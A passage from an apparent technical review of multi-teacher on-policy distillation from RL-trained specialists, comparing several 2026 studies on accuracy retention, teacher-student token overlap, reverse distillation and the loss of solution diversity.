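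Using several of these specialists didn't make up for their individual weaknesses. Students of one specialist had lost an average of 8.56 points on those competitions, and students of two or three lost 11.18. Mixed RL on the same combinations of problems did more damage than distillation, with a loss of 15.73 points.

Differences between the two experiments may explain why students of the outside teacher Qwen3-32B had a much smaller loss, even though Ma and colleagues' outside teacher failed. Wang and colleagues' student was a finished Qwen3 model, probably closer in style to Qwen3-32B than Ma and colleagues' student was to its teacher. Wang and colleagues' own specialists had also trained on narrow sets of problems. A teacher's scores may be easier to learn from when it comes from the same starting model as the student, but this doesn't make the teacher good at problems outside its training.

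Wang and colleagues also tested tasks that combine two domains, this time using only outside teachers. One student learned coding and long-document reading from separate teachers and improved on the benchmarks for both, but on questions about code in long documents it still scored 44%, while its teachers scored 50% and 58%. Another student learned coding and tool use, and its score on real software repairs rose from 6.63% to 8.05%, compared with the teacher's 9.84%. It isn't clear whether specialists trained from the student's own base would give the same results.

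Training with a checked reward sometimes achieved better results than distilling from teachers. In a small arithmetic experiment, a model learned two operations separately and then had to combine them. MOPD students levelled off at about 80% to 90% on the combinations, and mixed RL eventually overtook them. The model was very small and the task was chosen to be learnable, but the result illustrates what a developer may lose by distilling without a reward.

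One remedy is to keep the starting model as an extra teacher. Wang and colleagues added coding prompts scored by the starting model, Qwen3-8B, while a mathematics specialist taught the rest. Average accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 60.8% to 67.5%, or 16 more correct responses out of 240, with almost no loss on GSM8K. The starting model had scored 65.8%, so the student regained the lost AIME accuracy, though its small lead could be noise.

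### How closely teacher and student agree

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, studied specialists that had moved further from their starting model. They trained six specialists from an internal version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, using large-scale supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. At each point in the student's own responses, they compared the student's 32 most probable next tokens with the specialist's. They measured agreement as the overlap, meaning the share of the 32 that appeared on both lists.

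Initial overlap ranged from 68.8% for general reasoning to 85.5% for visual perception. Averaging the weights of the student and all six specialists before distillation raised each overlap by 2.5 to 6.5 points. The full recipe also trained on prompts that the specialist answered correctly and the student didn't, gave each specialist equal weight, and used a frozen copy of the averaged model as an extra teacher. A short final stage targeted abilities that still lagged.

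| Model | Average score | Share of specialists' gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70.10 | 0% |
| Average of the weights, no distillation | 70.96 | 24.1% |
| Ordinary MOPD | 71.17 | 30.0% |
| IM-MOPD, best earlier method | 72.95 | 79.8% |
| Full recipe | 73.57 | 97.0% |
| Specialists | 73.67 | 100% |

The percentages exaggerate the differences, because the specialists' entire gain was 3.57 points. Still, ordinary MOPD did much worse here than in Ma and colleagues' experiment, and it left the student 3.6 points below its starting score on business tasks that required tools. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026), which introduced IM-MOPD, found a similar pattern, in which ordinary MOPD nearly matched a finance specialist but did poorly at recovering the abilities of medical and tool-use specialists trained by supervised fine-tuning.

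When specialists stay close to the student, simpler methods may be enough. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites work by Xie and colleagues in which well-tuned training on the specialists' text matched MOPD for specialists with a shared base, and merging weights recovered most of the gains.

When Liang and colleagues removed parts of the recipe one at a time, removing the extra frozen teacher or the equal weighting did the most harm. Before the final stage, the recipe had recovered 91.3% of the gain, but only 60.8% without the frozen teacher. Like the results with Wang and colleagues' extra prompts, this suggests that students need some protection from being overwritten by their specialists.

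Choosing prompts by comparing the specialist's answers with the student's also checks the specialist's reliability more closely than choosing them by domain label. The check is rough because each model answers only once. If both solve a prompt half the time, the specialist will be right and the student wrong in a quarter of comparisons by chance.

Overlap helps predict whether a student can learn from a teacher's scores, but it doesn't measure how good the teacher is. Training on random prompts raised overlap more than training on selected ones, but recovered 13.9 points less of the gain. Overlap is also a poor test for lost modes. If the probability of a backward solution's first token falls from 20% to 0.1%, the token may still be among the 32 most probable, leaving the overlap unchanged. The average also covers every token in a response, and few of them determine the method.

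### Students that surpass their specialists

Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, use specialists without asking the student to match them. The student learns from a checked reward, as in RLVR. At each token, the method also compares the specialist with the version of it from before reinforcement learning, which gives a direction d, the way training changed the specialist's preferences. If g is the student's own reward gradient, scaled and written as changes to the token logits, the update becomes

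g + λ(d · g)d

where d has length 1 and λ is normally 0.5. The part of the student's update that lies along the specialist's direction therefore grows by half, and the rest stays the same. This holds even when the two point in opposite directions, although the method phases in that case gradually.

Four 4B specialists, each trained on a separate puzzle, were used to teach an 8B student. Each trained student's score is an average over five checkpoints, so it reflects how fast the student learned as well as how good it became.

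| Model | Knights & Knaves | Quantum Lock | String Manipulation | Countdown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 57.5% | 46.6% | 32.0% | 42.5% | 44.7% |
| Mixed RL | 64.9% | 43.9% | 35.9% | 46.0% | 47.7% |
| MOPD | 57.1% | 37.7% | 35.5% | 42.1% | 43.1% |
| Reverse distillation | 80.7% | 59.7% | 39.7% | 55.0% | 58.8% |

The student was twice the size of its teachers, which made them easier to surpass. But size can't explain its 11-point lead over mixed RL, because the mixed-RL model was also 8B. With a larger teacher (8B) and a smaller student (1.7B), the student scored 33.6% on AIME 2024, better than ordinary on-policy distillation (29.8%) but far below the teacher's 52.3%.

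The checked reward seems essential. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a related way to merge specialists, which scores the student's tokens by the difference between each specialist and its base model. In a separate comparison on three tasks, Park and colleagues found that a method using only such a difference as its reward averaged 37.8%, compared with 45.4% for GRPO and 60.8% for reverse distillation.

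It is less clear whether reverse distillation protects rare modes. Suppose the toy policy, with its two correct answers at 0.30 and 0.20, is the student, and it learns from a specialist whose training moved probability from the second answer to the first. When the student gives the second answer, the reward pushes that answer's logit up by 0.40, and reverse distillation increases this to 0.54. Ordinary distillation would tend to make that answer less likely.

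But the student gives the first answer more often. Averaged over all responses, the push on that answer rises from 0.15 to 0.1625, while the push on the other correct answer falls from 0.10 to 0.0875. The gap between them grows by half, so the common answer's lead grows faster than under RLVR alone. The imbalance is greater while the method is still phasing in updates that oppose the specialist.

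The effect on a real model could differ, because the specialist's direction changes from token to token. Park and colleagues print an AIME 2025 response in which the student had two valid options: completing the total of 2,016 directly or reaching it through an intermediate sum. The specialist's direction pointed towards the intermediate sum, but the method strengthened the student's direct route instead. This example shows a student departing from its teacher, but not whether the student keeps both routes.

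### What developers leave unmeasured

RL-trained specialists can be good teachers of single-attempt accuracy on the kinds of problems they trained on. Their reliability on other problems in the same subject and the variety of their correct solutions need separate testing.

The main results in these works include no count of solution modes and no pass@k for k above 8. Wang and colleagues report pass@8 in one comparison, where a student taught on broader data matched Qwen3-32B on AIME and beat it on AMC23. The teacher was an outside model, so the result doesn't show whether a student can still solve the range of problems that an RL-trained specialist no longer can. Ma and colleagues drew 32 responses to each AIME problem and Park and colleagues drew 16 for mathematics, but both report only average accuracy. They could calculate pass@32 and pass@16, respectively, from these responses.

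DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, whose developers used MOPD, were the most varied of the hosted models on ModeBench, though still narrow. Without results for their specialists, we can't tell whether distillation preserved some variety or removed it.

Park and colleagues' experiment would be a good way to test this, because one of its four tasks is Countdown, where a solver can count the modes that the specialist and each student use.
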